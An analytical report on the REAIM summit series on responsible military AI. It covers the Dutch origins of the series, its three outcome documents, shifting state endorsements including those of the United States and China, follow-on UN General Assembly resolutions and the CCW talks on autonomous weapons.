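# REAIM: the record and influence of the Netherlands' diplomacy on military AI

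## What is REAIM, and what did the Netherlands want from it?

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on armed forces' use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Netherlands started it with a two-day meeting in The Hague in February 2023. Summits followed in Seoul (September 2024) and A Coruña, Spain (February 2026). *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) reports that Kenya will host the next one in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Governments attend alongside companies, universities and campaign groups. Each summit has ended with a document that states may endorse: the REAIM Call to Action in The Hague, the REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) in Seoul and the REAIM Pathways to Action in A Coruña. An endorsement is a public declaration of political support and creates no legal duty.

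### Military AI before 2023

Until then, governments had discussed military AI together mainly in Geneva, and mainly as a question about autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon and now has 128 parties. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to work on the subject. By 2019 it had produced eleven non-binding guiding principles but had come little closer to a ban, as Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* noted a month after the meeting in The Hague. The group's more recent task, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, was to formulate elements of an "instrument" without prejudging whether it would be a treaty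 or something weaker.

The CCW and its expert group decide by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want. Russia did so at the treaty's review conference in November 2026 by refusing to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), who reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument and left its legal status open. They will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

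In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, the First Committee handles disarmament and international security. It includes every UN member and decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution. But its resolutions are only recommendations, so an outvoted government can carry on as before.

The Geneva talks did not cover most of what armies do with AI. Software that sorts drone footage, schedules repairs or ranks possible targets for an officer to consider is not an autonomous weapon, so the expert group had no mandate to discuss it. National and alliance policies did cover some of these uses. The United States published ethical principles for all its military AI in February 2020, and the NATO allies agreed on shared principles in 2021. But most of the world's governments had no part in writing these policies.

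### From a call for a treaty to an agenda

The Dutch initiative began with a more ambitious request than anything the summits have attempted. In April 2019, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019), members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, proposed that the government press for a treaty or other binding rules on new potential weapons of mass destruction, as broadly supported and as far-reaching as possible. Two and a half years later, the foreign minister, Knapen, told the house that the government would act on the motion by holding a conference on AI. His letter, in the Tweede Kamer's file on international security, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021), gives the aim as a concrete step towards international agreements on norms, on the basis of existing law.

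By July 2022 the wording had softened again. Wopke Hoekstra, the next foreign minister, and Kajsa Ollongren, the defence minister, now wanted to give the question higher political priority and agree on a joint international agenda with as many countries as possible. Their letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022) defined the subject as the use of force and the preparation and decisions that lead to it, including data analysis and decision support. The ministers wanted companies and researchers to take part because civilian firms and laboratories do most AI development. They ruled out using the conference to try to reach decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

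Another letter in the same file, the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023) of 26 January, repeated these aims three weeks before the summit and added the hope of a final declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023* gives a simpler, public version. It lists three purposes, none of which is to set rules: a higher place on the political agenda, a wide group of participants ready to contribute to next steps, and more shared knowledge.

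From the start, the Netherlands wanted REAIM to address the risks of military AI without giving up the technology. The Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence organised the summit together, and the Defence Ministry wanted AI for its own forces. The Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* of September 2022, which invited outside organisations to run sessions, described military AI as essential for technologically advanced armed forces before it mentioned any risk. Knapen had already written of keeping the country's technological edge and a level playing field for Dutch companies. The ministers spoke of a balance between addressing the risks and recognising the need for the technology, and every text the summits have produced reflects that balance.

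Some members of parliament wanted the government to go further. In a written exchange, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023), Hammelburg of the liberal party D66 asked why the government had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. Ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach, which should contribute to stronger regulation in time. They saw little support for negotiating a ban outside the CCW. They added that all the major military powers belong to that treaty, and that it was very doubtful a new agreement could work without them. They considered the summit's own goal amply met, pointing to the 80 national delegations and the 2,000 participants from more than 100 countries.

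REAIM had met that standard before the delegates went home, so it is a poor one for judging the years since. The ministers' report on the results, the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023) of 23 June, offers a more demanding standard by naming international agreements on norms for military AI as the ultimate aim. In December 2025 their successors, the defence and foreign ministers, told the house in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025) that diverging geopolitical interests limit the prospects for such norms.

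### How a summit produces its text

The host changes each time. South Korea co-hosted the meeting in The Hague and announced there that it would organise the next one, in Seoul, which the Netherlands co-hosted. For A Coruña, the two earlier hosts worked with Spain as a "troika", so that the people who had drafted one document could help draft the next.

Consultation starts long before each summit. Before the first, Dutch officials spent about eighteen months sounding out governments from every region. They held closer talks with a group of 17 countries about the political outcome, and met companies, academics and campaign groups separately. Before the third, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations in partnership with France, Kenya and Pakistan. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) facilitated these consultations, and *The Global Prism of Military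 AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises them. UNIDIR has also advised each host government, so its assessments of REAIM are those of a participant.

The summit combines a public programme with a closed meeting of governments. In The Hague, anyone who registered could attend panels, company demonstrations and more than 45 smaller sessions, most of them run by outside organisations. Government representatives, many of them ministers, met privately on the second day. After such a meeting, the host publishes the document with the names of the states that endorse it, and others can join later. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore research school, counted 40 endorsers of the Pathways to Action three weeks after the A Coruña summit. The running list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* has reached 45.

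The main difference from the CCW is that a government that dislikes a REAIM text can decline to endorse it but cannot stop others from endorsing it. It also loses nothing by staying away.

The Dutch government did not invite Russia to the 2023 summit because of the invasion of Ukraine, AFP's *Killer AI?* (2023) reported shortly beforehand. It did invite China, as a key player in technology and AI. Russia's exclusion is hard to reconcile with the ministers' answer to Hammelburg. If an agreement on autonomous weapons is of doubtful use without the major military powers, then so are norms on military AI in general when one of those powers is absent. The Dutch could reply that REAIM was meant to start a discussion, which can begin without everyone. That is reasonable for a first summit, but less so for a process whose ultimate aim is international agreement.

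### What the three documents ask of states

The Call to Action, which never uses the word "weapon", is mostly a list of acknowledgements. In the first 16 of its 25 paragraphs, the endorsers recognise, affirm or see a need for various things. The call itself is in the last nine, where they invite states to draw up national strategies and principles, train people, exchange good practice and keep talking. Just Security's analysis fairly described the document as unspecific about measures and prudent in its commitments.

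The Blueprint for Action deals more directly with combat. It names the uses that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons and combat decision-support systems, and sets out principles for all of them. The Pathways to Action turns these principles into administrative tasks, inviting states to keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, appoint a national focal point such as a chief responsible AI officer, and consider crisis-communication arrangements with other states.

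The texts become more specific about international law, though not at every point. The Hague document refers only generally to international law and legal obligations. In Seoul, states named the UN Charter, human rights law and international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits the conduct of war. They also encouraged legal review procedures, in which a government checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. The A Coruña document no longer mentions the Charter, but it plainly instructs states to conduct such reviews for AI-enabled weapons and methods of warfare. The instruction applies only in line with each state's existing obligations, so endorsing the document would not require a state to conduct reviews if it has no such duty today.

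Testing shows the clearest progress. In 2023 it appeared in a single sentence, a warning that adopting AI late may bring military disadvantage and that adopting it without sufficient testing may cause inadvertent harm. In 2024 states committed only to further discussion of measures such as rigorous testing protocols. Under the 2026 text, states should build testing requirements into policy, doctrine and procurement, certify systems where appropriate, and tie each system to the uses it was tested for. An army that followed this would retest software validated for spotting tanks in open desert before using it in a city.

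The record on human control is less clear. All three documents say that humans remain responsible for the use of force, but in different terms. In The Hague, states said they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI. This is a promise of effort, and it covers military decisions in general. The Seoul text is much firmer, stating that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". A separate clause provides for appropriate human involvement, including measures that relate to "human judgement and control over the use of force". The A Coruña text keeps the idea of responsibility and adds ways to apply it. It says that states and individuals, rather than machines and algorithms, bear legal and ethical responsibility for omissions as well as actions, and that governments should encourage clear chains of command and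 consider digital forensics and after-action investigations. But it replaces the clause on control over the use of force with a statement that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it, with a degree of human involvement that depends on the context, the function and the risks.

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a target proposed by software, and the target turns out to be a family home. The 2026 text strengthens accountability on paper, in that there should be a record of what the system showed and a named person who answers for the decision. But the 2024 text was already vague about how much control that person should have before the strike, and the 2026 text is weaker still, leaving governments more room to decide.

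In its background note for the A Coruña summit, the Spanish Foreign Ministry said the Seoul Blueprint contained principles to ensure "meaningful human control". That phrase is not in the Blueprint. Its absence matters because campaigners and governments have argued over the phrase for years. Hoekstra and Ollongren told parliament in April 2023 that states had not agreed on what it means.

The Pathways to Action also leaves out nuclear weapons, whereas the 2024 Blueprint has a clause on keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions about their use. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That reasoning explains why those states would resist the legally binding agreement recommended by the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body the Netherlands launched in 2023. It explains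 less well why the Blueprint's softer clause disappeared, since the United States had endorsed the Blueprint.

### What would count as success

Breadth of support is the easiest thing to measure, because the hosts publish lists of endorsing states. RSIS treats endorsement as an indicator of how far states will accept limits on military AI, but it is a rough one, since both the text and world politics change between summits. A shorter list may mean that the text was more demanding, that relations between governments had worsened, or that officials had tired of signing declarations.

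Support from the leading military powers is worth assessing separately, because two endorsements from states with a lot of military AI would change more than fifty from states with little. The Dutch ministers shared this view in June 2023, when they identified the United States and China as the two most important players.

They had also planned from the start to take the agenda to the UN and regional organisations. Effects there can in principle be traced through a resolution's sponsors, its wording and diplomats' accounts. That something happened after the first summit is weak evidence that the summit caused it, because interest in military AI was rising everywhere after 2022 and some of what followed would have happened anyway.

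The most important measure of REAIM's influence is what armed forces do, but this is also where there is the least evidence. None of the three documents requires the states that endorse it to report on what they have done. The only concrete product the Call to Action invites is a national strategy, and the United States, the United Kingdom and France already had strategies before REAIM existed. A strategy published after 2023 is therefore evidence of REAIM's influence only if the government concerned links it to REAIM, in the strategy or elsewhere.

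## How has support changed, and where do the United States and China stand?

Support for REAIM's documents rose slightly between The Hague and Seoul, then fell sharply in A Coruña, where neither the United States nor China endorsed the text. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) published a list of 57 supporters on the closing day of the first summit. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that 61 states supported the Seoul document (*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024). Waldersee reported for Reuters that 35 of the 85 countries attending in A Coruña had endorsed the Pathways to Action by the end of the summit (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). Ten more had joined by July.

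| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States attending | 80 | More than 90 | 85 |
| Endorsements at the close | 57 | 61 | 35 |
| Endorsements later | No separate figure | No separate figure | 40 (late February), 45 (July) |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

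The share of attending governments that endorsed the summit's document fell from about seven in ten in The Hague to roughly two in three in Seoul and four in ten in A Coruña. Waldersee gives the A Coruña share as "around a third", which is too low. Including late endorsements raises it to just over half, assuming those governments attended the summit.

### Why published counts differ

The earliest figure for 2023 is the outlier. On the closing day, Reuters reported in *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* that more than 60 countries had signed. A month later Just Security counted 57, the same number as in the Government of the Netherlands' list, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023). Journalists probably received a rounded or provisional number before the list was final. Later descriptions such as "more than 50" and "nearly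 60" are imprecise but consistent with 57. The list's title presumably includes "Territories" because of Palestine, which is on the list and which the Netherlands did not recognise as a state.

Attendance figures vary because some count governments and others count the home countries of all participants. For 2023, the Dutch ministers reported 80 national delegations and participants from 100 countries. For Seoul, the South Korean ministry said that representatives of over 90 states took part in the ministerial meeting. Lee, in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, wrote that 96 nations had sent government representatives, while Daum, in *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), gave 96 as the number of home countries of all 1,952 participants. By either count, at least 30 governments came to Seoul and did not endorse the Blueprint.

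The 2024 figure has a more serious weakness because South Korea's announcement gives a total without naming the states, so outsiders cannot check it or compare it state by state with the other two figures.

The figures for 2026 differ mainly because the list kept growing. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* used the closing figure of 35 a week after the summit. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February, Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) has 39, and Harjani had 45 by early July. Measured at the close of each summit, support fell by 43 per cent, from 61 in Seoul to 35 in A Coruña. Using the July figure of 45 reduces the fall to 26 per cent, but that comparison is biased in A Coruña's favour because it includes five months of later endorsements for the Pathways and none for the Blueprint.

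### Which states left and which joined

The Dutch list of 2023 and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's list of 45 have 33 names in common. Another 24 appear only on the Dutch list and 12 only on the Spanish one.

| Region | Only on the 2023 list | Only on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Serbia, Slovakia | Albania, Austria, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Ukraine |
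| Middle East and North Africa | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia, Yemen | None |
| Asia and the Caucasus | Azerbaijan, China, Malaysia, Mongolia | Pakistan, Philippines |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Rwanda, Zimbabwe | Ghana, Kenya, Senegal |
| Americas | El Salvador, United States | Panama |

The losses are heaviest in the Arab world, where eight governments endorsed the Call to Action and only Morocco has endorsed the Pathways. Europe gained six endorsers and lost nine, all of them in the centre and east of the continent, including Poland and the three Baltic states. Sub-Saharan Africa is the only region in the table with a net gain, although neither of its two endorsers in 2023 is among its three in 2026. Europe's share of the list rose, from 31 of 57 endorsers in 2023 to 28 of 45 in 2026, not counting Turkey and the Caucasus.

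None of the 24 is known to have renounced the Call to Action. They have not endorsed its latest successor, and some of them stopped endorsing before A Coruña. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (January 2025) named Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines as the only Southeast Asian endorsers of the Seoul Blueprint. So Malaysia had already stopped by then, and the Philippines, which looks like a newcomer in 2026, had joined in Seoul. Brunei endorsed the Blueprint but is missing from the Spanish list. Without the other names from 2024, it is unclear how many of the 24 endorsed the Blueprint but not the Pathways.

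Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit, and both Kenya and Pakistan were partners in the UNIDIR consultations before A Coruña. This is some evidence that involving governments in the preparations wins their support, though governments that already liked the idea were also the most likely to volunteer.

Several states with large or technically advanced armed forces, including Israel, Russia and India, endorsed neither the 2023 Call to Action nor the 2026 document. Just Security counts Israel and Russia among the notable absences in 2026, but they don't explain any of the decline in support because they hadn't endorsed in 2023 either. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, four endorsed in 2023 (the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom) and three in 2026 (France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan).

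### What the fall can and cannot show

RSIS puts part of the blame on the delay to the third summit, which had been planned for the second half of 2025, and thinks governments lost momentum while they waited. The summits were never annual, though Harjani says the delay disrupted an annual rhythm. Support rose at Seoul after a gap of nineteen months, and the gap before A Coruña was only seventeen. The delay of about five months may have mattered for another reason. A summit in September 2025 would have come before two developments. In October the United States turned against the UN's work on military AI, and by the time delegates met in Spain, Europeans were worried that Washington might annex Greenland.

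Another explanation is that the text had become more demanding, which is plausible for some states but does not fit the whole record. Yasmin Afina, the UNIDIR researcher who advised the organisers and was close to the drafting, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Just Security also links the absence of key states to the move to more detailed measures, while acknowledging that no government had officially explained its decision. However, the Blueprint was also more specific than its predecessor, and it attracted more endorsements. The ten governments that joined after A Coruña also accepted the same text they had not endorsed at the summit, though some may only have been waiting for clearance from their capitals.

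Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where relations were heading, had made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreement. Horowitz and Kahn give a fuller version of this explanation, in which a government unsure of its standing with Washington, or to a lesser extent with Beijing, will not want to endorse principles that either might oppose. If this is right, the states that dropped out should be the ones that most need American goodwill. Poland, the Baltic states, Jordan, Kuwait and Qatar fit this pattern well, since they all depend heavily on the United States for their security. But Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and the United Kingdom depend on it too, and they endorsed anyway.

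Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, gave Reuters a different account, saying that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries carry on. In the textbook version, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had agreed. This explains well why a binding treaty is hard to get, but it is less convincing for a document that imposes no legal duty. Ukraine also fits the account poorly. It has at least as much to lose as any other endorser from limits on how it fights, yet it endorsed the Pathways on the closing day of the third summit, having not attended the first.

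Political caution probably explains more of the fall in endorsements than the text or the delay does, but the lists cannot confirm this because they record only who endorsed, not why. They do show that REAIM has kept a core of 33 endorsers through a change of text, a war in Europe and a change of policy in Washington, and that support outside this core is unstable.

### China

China endorsed the Call to Action and has endorsed nothing since. Waldersee reports that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", endorsed a blueprint at the two earlier summits. This is correct for Seoul but wrong for The Hague. China is on the Dutch list of supporters, and Lee correctly noted its endorsement in a 2024 Reuters article, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. Some online reference texts wrongly count Russia among the supporters of the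 Call to Action. Russia is not on the list, and the organisers had not invited it.

China supported the 2023 summit, but Reuters reported at the time that it recommended working through the UN. Chinese officials joined the regional consultation for Asia in 2024, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China also sent a representative to Seoul but declined to endorse the Blueprint, as did some 30 other governments in attendance, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

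Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published just before the A Coruña meeting, gives the most specific explanation, which is that China objected mainly to the language on nuclear weapons. The clause, in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), applies to both "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Yet RSIS noted that two months after Seoul, the Chinese and American leaders met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

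China therefore cannot have rejected the basic principle. Two other explanations are possible, though both are conjecture. China may have disliked the wording, because "informing" a nuclear decision includes early warning and intelligence analysis, where a military might well want AI, whereas the Lima statement concerned only the decision itself. Or China may have preferred to give such an assurance directly to the United States, as one nuclear power to another, instead of in a document drafted by middle powers.

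The nuclear clause explains only China's refusal in 2024, because the Pathways to Action omits the clause and China still did not endorse it. China's preference for the UN is not a sufficient explanation either, because China already held that view when it endorsed the Call to Action. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, about the separate American declaration in November 2023, cited analysts who thought that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options. This fits all three summits better than any other account, since China took part in every one but endorsed only the Call to Action, which asked for little beyond more discussion. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* attributes the refusal in Seoul to "strategic reasons",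 which may well be true but is too general to test.

### The United States

American support changed with the government. Under President Biden, the United States took an active part in the first two summits and endorsed both documents. Under President Trump, it sent a much smaller delegation to A Coruña than it had to Seoul and did not endorse the Pathways. China also sent a much smaller delegation to A Coruña than to Seoul.

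Washington gave no official reason for that decision. The closest it came was in explaining its October 2025 vote against a UN resolution on military AI. The administration warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", and added that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. These objections do not clearly apply to REAIM, which has no central authority, is not part of the UN and lets each government decide what to do.

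American defence policy better explains the US position. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, published four weeks before the summit, called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". Just Security found that the strategy mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepted no constraint on military AI beyond "any lawful use". That policy gives the United States little reason to endorse the Pathways, much of which covers measures the law does not already require, such as audit trails and incident reporting. Just Security had therefore predicted before the summit that the United States would not drive the discussions.

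The change of government is also a reason to doubt that the United States refused the Pathways because they were more detailed than the Blueprint. The Biden administration had endorsed the Blueprint, and its own declaration on military AI contained ten measures, so it seems unlikely that it would have refused the Pathways for being too practical.

### The Political Declaration

That declaration, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, began at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented it there and invited all states to join in "implementing international norms", according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. So the United States and China both endorsed the Dutch text, but the United States also promoted its own declaration and China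 promoted the UN route.

Like the REAIM documents, the Political Declaration is not legally binding. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states that military AI must comply with applicable international law and that its use needs to be accountable, including through "a responsible human chain of command and control". The declaration was a US-led arrangement among governments, whereas the Call to Action also addressed companies and universities.

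Support for the US political declaration on military AI grew quickly. Wang reported in mid-November 2023 that 45 countries had endorsed it, not including China. A week later, Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, gave the total as 47. By late November 2024 it was 58, close to the 61 countries that had endorsed REAIM's Blueprint.

The endorsing states held one plenary meeting, in 2024, and formed three working groups, on assurance (showing that a system works as intended), accountability and oversight. Harjani dates the meeting to November, but a press report on the effort's leadership, which Harjani links to, appeared in March, so the earlier date is almost certainly right. The work stopped after the US administration changed in January 2025.

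The American declaration does not seem to have taken endorsers away from REAIM. REAIM's total rose while the United States was recruiting for the declaration, and governments could endorse both with little difficulty. The Seoul Blueprint names the declaration in a list of related initiatives, which it says should be "synergistic and complementary". Launching the declaration in The Hague also gave the United States a reason to want the Dutch summit to succeed. The declaration does not seem to have put China off either. China endorsed the Call to Action at the same summit where the United States presented the declaration, and Just Security's account of China's refusal in Seoul names the nuclear clause as the main objection.

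REAIM and the declaration competed over practical work. Governments that wanted to compare methods for testing or oversight could do so in the declaration's working groups, while REAIM concentrated on its summits, consultations and next document. This division of labour was sensible as long as the United States kept the working groups going. When it stopped, the field lost those groups at the same time as REAIM lost an influential supporter.

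Just Security saw this as an opening for REAIM to take over the operational questions the declaration had left behind. After A Coruña, Horowitz and Kahn similarly suggested that REAIM take on some of the declaration's capacity-building, meaning practical help for governments with less expertise. RSIS had proposed in January 2025, before the American withdrawal, that each of the five co-hosts lead a REAIM working group, and Harjani was still recommending in July 2026 that REAIM set up such groups.

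## Has REAIM changed the debates at the UN and on autonomous weapons?

REAIM has had a traceable effect in the UN General Assembly, where the Netherlands and South Korea, the hosts of its first two summits, began a series of resolutions on military AI in 2024. No comparable evidence shows that it influenced the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons. Those talks advanced a little in 2026, but their own mandate, a separate Austrian campaign and a decade of earlier work explain that progress better than REAIM does.

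### Three resolutions in three years

A few weeks after the Seoul summit of September 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a draft resolution on military AI in the UN General Assembly's First Committee. The United States co-sponsored it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239, and the Netherlands and South Korea have introduced a new text every autumn since.

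| Resolution | First Committee vote | What it set in motion |
|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (2024) | 165 to 2 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 80/58 (2025) | 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 |
| Successor (2026) | 171 in favour | A "structured dialogue" |

In its *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), the UN General Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres only to collect governments' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons, and to catalogue the norms that others had already proposed. His report, A/80/78, came out in June 2025.

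Resolution 80/58 made that report the agenda for a meeting, where states were to discuss its conclusions, the proposed norms and possible next steps, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which quotes the resolution. The office would then give the First Committee a written factual summary, which would record what delegates said without committing anyone to anything.

*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the committee approved this second text on 6 November 2025, although some accounts put the vote in October. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 167 votes to 5, according to the UN meeting record.

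These majorities are much larger than REAIM's list of endorsers, which never exceeded 61. But voting for a report or a meeting commits a government to much less than endorsing principles for its own armed forces. Support shrinks quickly when a text contains stronger demands, as another resolution from the same weeks of 2025 shows. That resolution, on AI in nuclear command and control, called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the weapons' use. Klare reported that the committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, a year after endorsing a similar clause in the Seoul Blueprint.

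### What the resolutions took from REAIM

The sponsors' most important borrowing from REAIM was its subject. Before 2024, the Assembly's work on military AI had centred on autonomous weapons. Resolution 79/239 follows the broader scope that the Dutch ministers had set for REAIM in 2022, with autonomous weapons left to the CCW. Its title uses REAIM's phrase "in the military domain", and its preamble stresses "responsible application". It also pairs opportunities with challenges, the balance the Dutch had wanted from the beginning.

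Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. The resolution names the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, as the Blueprint did three months earlier but the Call to Action did not. But diplomats cite all three in many UN texts and would probably have done so here without the Blueprint.

Some of the wording of Resolution 80/58 seems to come from Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons. It urges states to address military AI from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives". Austria's resolution of the same year, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has the identical list, which Austria had been using since 2023. The Dutch and South Koreans seem to have borrowed Austria's procedure as well. Austria's 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report on governments' views, and its next one led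 to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The resolutions on military AI went through the same two stages a year later.

The UN General Assembly has taken up little of the summits' practical content. It has ordered a report and meetings, but it has not told armed forces to test systems, keep audit trails or set up incident reporting.

Without REAIM, someone would probably still have brought military AI to the General Assembly by the middle of the decade. China was already asking for a UN process in 2023, and Austria had shown how to start one. REAIM more plausibly determined who wrote the text, when, and how broadly they defined the subject. The Dutch had planned from the start to take the agenda to the UN, and they arrived there with South Korea as a partner and with governments they had been consulting for over two years. Introducing the 2025 draft, the Dutch delegate spoke of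 a "cross regional core group" and open consultations, according to a UN transcript. The effect of the summits is harder to separate from that of Dutch and South Korean diplomacy in general, since the same two foreign ministries ran both.

### The meeting of June 2026

The informal exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices. Experts described systems already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants worried that faster decisions leave commanders less time to think, raising the risk of escalation and civilian deaths.

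Participants proposed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus on any of these, but largely agreed that more consultation would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to spend the summer working out what the Assembly should do next.

The United States boycotted the meeting, less than two years after co-sponsoring the first resolution. In between, it had voted against the second, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that the United States also opposed putting emerging technologies on the 2026 agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all UN members that drafts recommendations by consensus. As a result, the commission could meet only informally, to discuss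 its working methods.

Russia had voted against both resolutions but came to Geneva with a working paper. Its delegate accepted a multilateral dialogue, provided that it worked by consensus and included all the big powers, but rejected binding measures. He called REAIM "destructive" and said it was an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. Russia was never invited to REAIM, so its criticism was predictable. The complaint has some basis, though, because the sponsors of the UN resolutions also founded a summit series that excluded a permanent member of the Security Council.

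Russia proposed holding further talks in the Disarmament Commission. Just Security calls the proposal mischievous because the United States had just prevented the commission from meeting formally and any single member can block its recommendations.

China voted in favour in 2025, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. It also criticised the United States, which did not attend, for weak oversight of its AI companies. The UN track has therefore kept China's support, while REAIM lost its endorsement after 2023. That fits China's long-standing preference for the UN, but China has not yet had to accept any limit there. Just Security expects it to be cautious about anything that would constrain its military advantages.

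### A working group, or something less

Most states at the exchanges wanted a new, universal process at the UN, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious form. This is a temporary UN body that any member state may join, mandated to discuss a subject and report back. Several delegations thought such a group would achieve more by focusing on a few topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, than by covering military AI as a whole.

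The First Committee would vote in October 2026, a month before the CCW decided the future of its own expert group. Many governments wanted to know the CCW's decision before committing to a new forum. Just Security concluded that a working group would find broad support but might not be set up soon.

The committee voted on 30 October. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports 171 votes in favour of a text that provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. That sounds like more than a single three-day meeting but less than a working group that has to produce recommendations. The CCW's decision was three weeks away, so the sponsors had good reason to choose a form they could upgrade later. The total is five higher than in 2025, but it does not show whether Washington or Moscow had changed its vote. Nguyen, writing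 for the South Korean government's website, also calls this the only UN resolution of its kind, but there is another on AI and nuclear command.

The rules of procedure will matter as much as the format. If a future working group decides by majority, the United States and Russia can dismiss the result as other countries' decision. Just Security suggests offering them a consensus rule, to assure them that they can block anything they dislike. This might persuade Russia to take part, and perhaps a later American administration, but the CCW also works by consensus, and many governments blame that rule for its slow progress.

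Meanwhile, UNIDIR has built up its own forum. During the June meetings it opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which has received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The United States is therefore funding UN research and discussion even though it objects to governing military AI through the General Assembly. UNIDIR has advised every REAIM host and presumably learned from the work, but no evidence shows that the summits led to the centre. The ABC article describes UNIDIR's forum as the first international one where key players can tackle the issue, which overlooks REAIM.

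### What happened in the CCW

The Netherlands also has a prominent role in the CCW, but this does not by itself show that REAIM influenced the talks there. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, has chaired the GGE since 2024. The group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. Under its versions, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. They would regulate the others, for example by requiring human judgement and control suited to the circumstances and by limiting the kinds of target or the length of an operation.

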